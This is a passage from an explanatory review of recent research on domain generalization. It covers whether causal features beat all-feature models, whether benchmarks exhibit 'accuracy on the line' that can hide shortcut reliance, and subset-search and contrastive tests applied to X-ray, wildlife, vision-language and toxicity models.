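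Nastl and Hardt suggest one explanation for why using all the features works. They write that if each environment is a positive reweighting of the others, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true under covariate shift, where the weights depend only on the features. It can fail if the weights also depend on the label, as on the confounded farm, where the subsidy reverses the best prediction from fertiliser.

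### Were the supposed causes stable?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the features labeled causal were often the unstable ones. For three tasks where the full models had a large advantage, they examined Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of how each feature's relation to the outcome changed between environments. In the income task, place of birth and race were labeled causal but had some of the largest changes. Many non-causal features had almost no change. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt had either misclassified features or missed confounders.

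A third possibility is effect modification, in which a feature is a real cause in two places but has a different effect in each, as with fertiliser on different Zambian soils. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation with the equation

y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise,

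where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s controls how the latter are related to the outcome. Training data have s = 1. Suppose there is one other feature, all the variances are 1, x and r are independent, and a = b = 1. If s stays at 1, the model that uses both features has an average squared error of 1 and the causal model has an error of 2. If s changes to −1, the errors are 5 and 2. The full model is better as long as s is above 0.5, so the correlation has to lose half its strength before leaving it out pays.

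The simulation shows how much depends on the size of the shift, but it isn't a clean test of causal features. The equation generates y from r, so on the usual reading r would also be a cause of y, with an effect that changes sign.

Zuo and Wang's explanation, that non-causal features can stand in for unrecorded causes, can hold even if Nastl and Hardt classified every feature correctly. Zuo and Wang give the example of laboratory measurements, which carry information about a patient's unobserved condition, but a change in how hospitals measure or report them can weaken that link. Their method for choosing when to use such features improved predictions only slightly on census income data.

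### Do the benchmarks test the right thing?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks cannot reveal reliance on misleading correlations, because the correlations do not change in a harmful way between the training and test data. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading data sets they examined still showed accuracy on the line.

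An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition: the non-causal correlation reverses or becomes much weaker relative to the noise. *Spawrious* (2023) criticizes a satellite-image benchmark on similar grounds. The benchmark's test images come from later years than its training images, but the correlations a model could have learned do not reverse.

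The argument is convincing about what the benchmarks cannot show. A model could perform well in the farm's second region and still rely on fertiliser. But the argument does not show how often harmful reversals happen in practice. Keeping only data sets on which accurate models fail would let researchers study how models cope with such shifts, but not how common the shifts are. A developer who expects changes like those in the existing benchmarks can still reasonably choose the most accurate model.

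Nastl and Hardt think supporters of causal methods should find real data sets where those methods succeed. They suggest predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, or deaths in hospital after a change of record-keeping system. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

The other 2025 paper led by Salaudeen looks for failures inside existing benchmarks. Its method, OODSelect, searches the test data for a subset on which models with higher accuracy on the original distribution do worse. The researchers used some models to choose the subset and different ones to check it. For chest X-rays, the training images came from four collections and the test images from a fifth:

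| Test data | All test images | Selected subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.86 | −0.60 (55,000 of 71,433 images) |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.89 | −0.77 (1,000 of 6,122 images) |

The figures are correlations between models' accuracy on the original distribution and on the test data. The wildlife pictures came from automatic cameras in four places, one of which supplied the test images. The search tended to leave out clear daylight pictures of bobcats and to select infrared pictures and pictures of partly hidden animals. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong. Difficult images alone therefore do not explain the negative correlations.

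The size of the X-ray subset is less striking than it looks, because the search can discard images on which better models do well. Suppose model A is right on 90 of 100 images, model B is right on 80, and both are right on 75. If we drop the 15 images that only A gets right, A is right on 75 of the remaining 85 and B on 80. The less accurate model is now more accurate on a subset containing 85% of the original data, whatever the reason for A's mistakes.

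The check on separate models is more informative. A subset chosen using one group of models also reversed the ranking in another group, even when the two groups had different types of architecture, so the more accurate models share some of their mistakes. Reliance on the same misleading features would explain this, but so would a systematic difference in how hospitals label X-rays. The correlations alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

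### Large pretrained models

The X-ray and wildlife results come from models trained on the data set in question. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with vision-language models, which learn from large amounts of images and text and can classify pictures without further training. The correlations on the selected subsets were again positive. They ranged from 0.62 on a collection of everyday objects to 1.00 on tissue samples, with 0.94 on chest X-rays.

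Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. The vision-language models may not have been trained on data from either the original or the new distribution, in which case the comparison does not measure a shift from their training data. Or they may have been trained on both, since many of the data sets are public. The search also chose the subsets using other models' mistakes, so there is no particular reason to expect a model with different weaknesses to fail on them.

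For text, the same researchers trained 710 models, from BERT to GPT-2, to recognise toxic comments. Models that were more accurate on the original distribution tended to be less accurate on about half of the test comments. These language models are small and old by current standards. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) question whether tests on shifted data are a good way to detect reliance on shortcuts. For question-answering models, they compare the results of these tests with specific failures that other researchers had already documented.

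A tester can edit individual inputs to see what a large model relies on without knowing what it was trained on. D'Amour and colleagues call this a *contrastive evaluation*. For the chest tube, the tester would digitally remove the tube from an X-ray of a collapsed lung and check whether the diagnosis changes. The lung is the same in both images, so if the edit leaves no other traces, a changed diagnosis shows that the model was using the tube.
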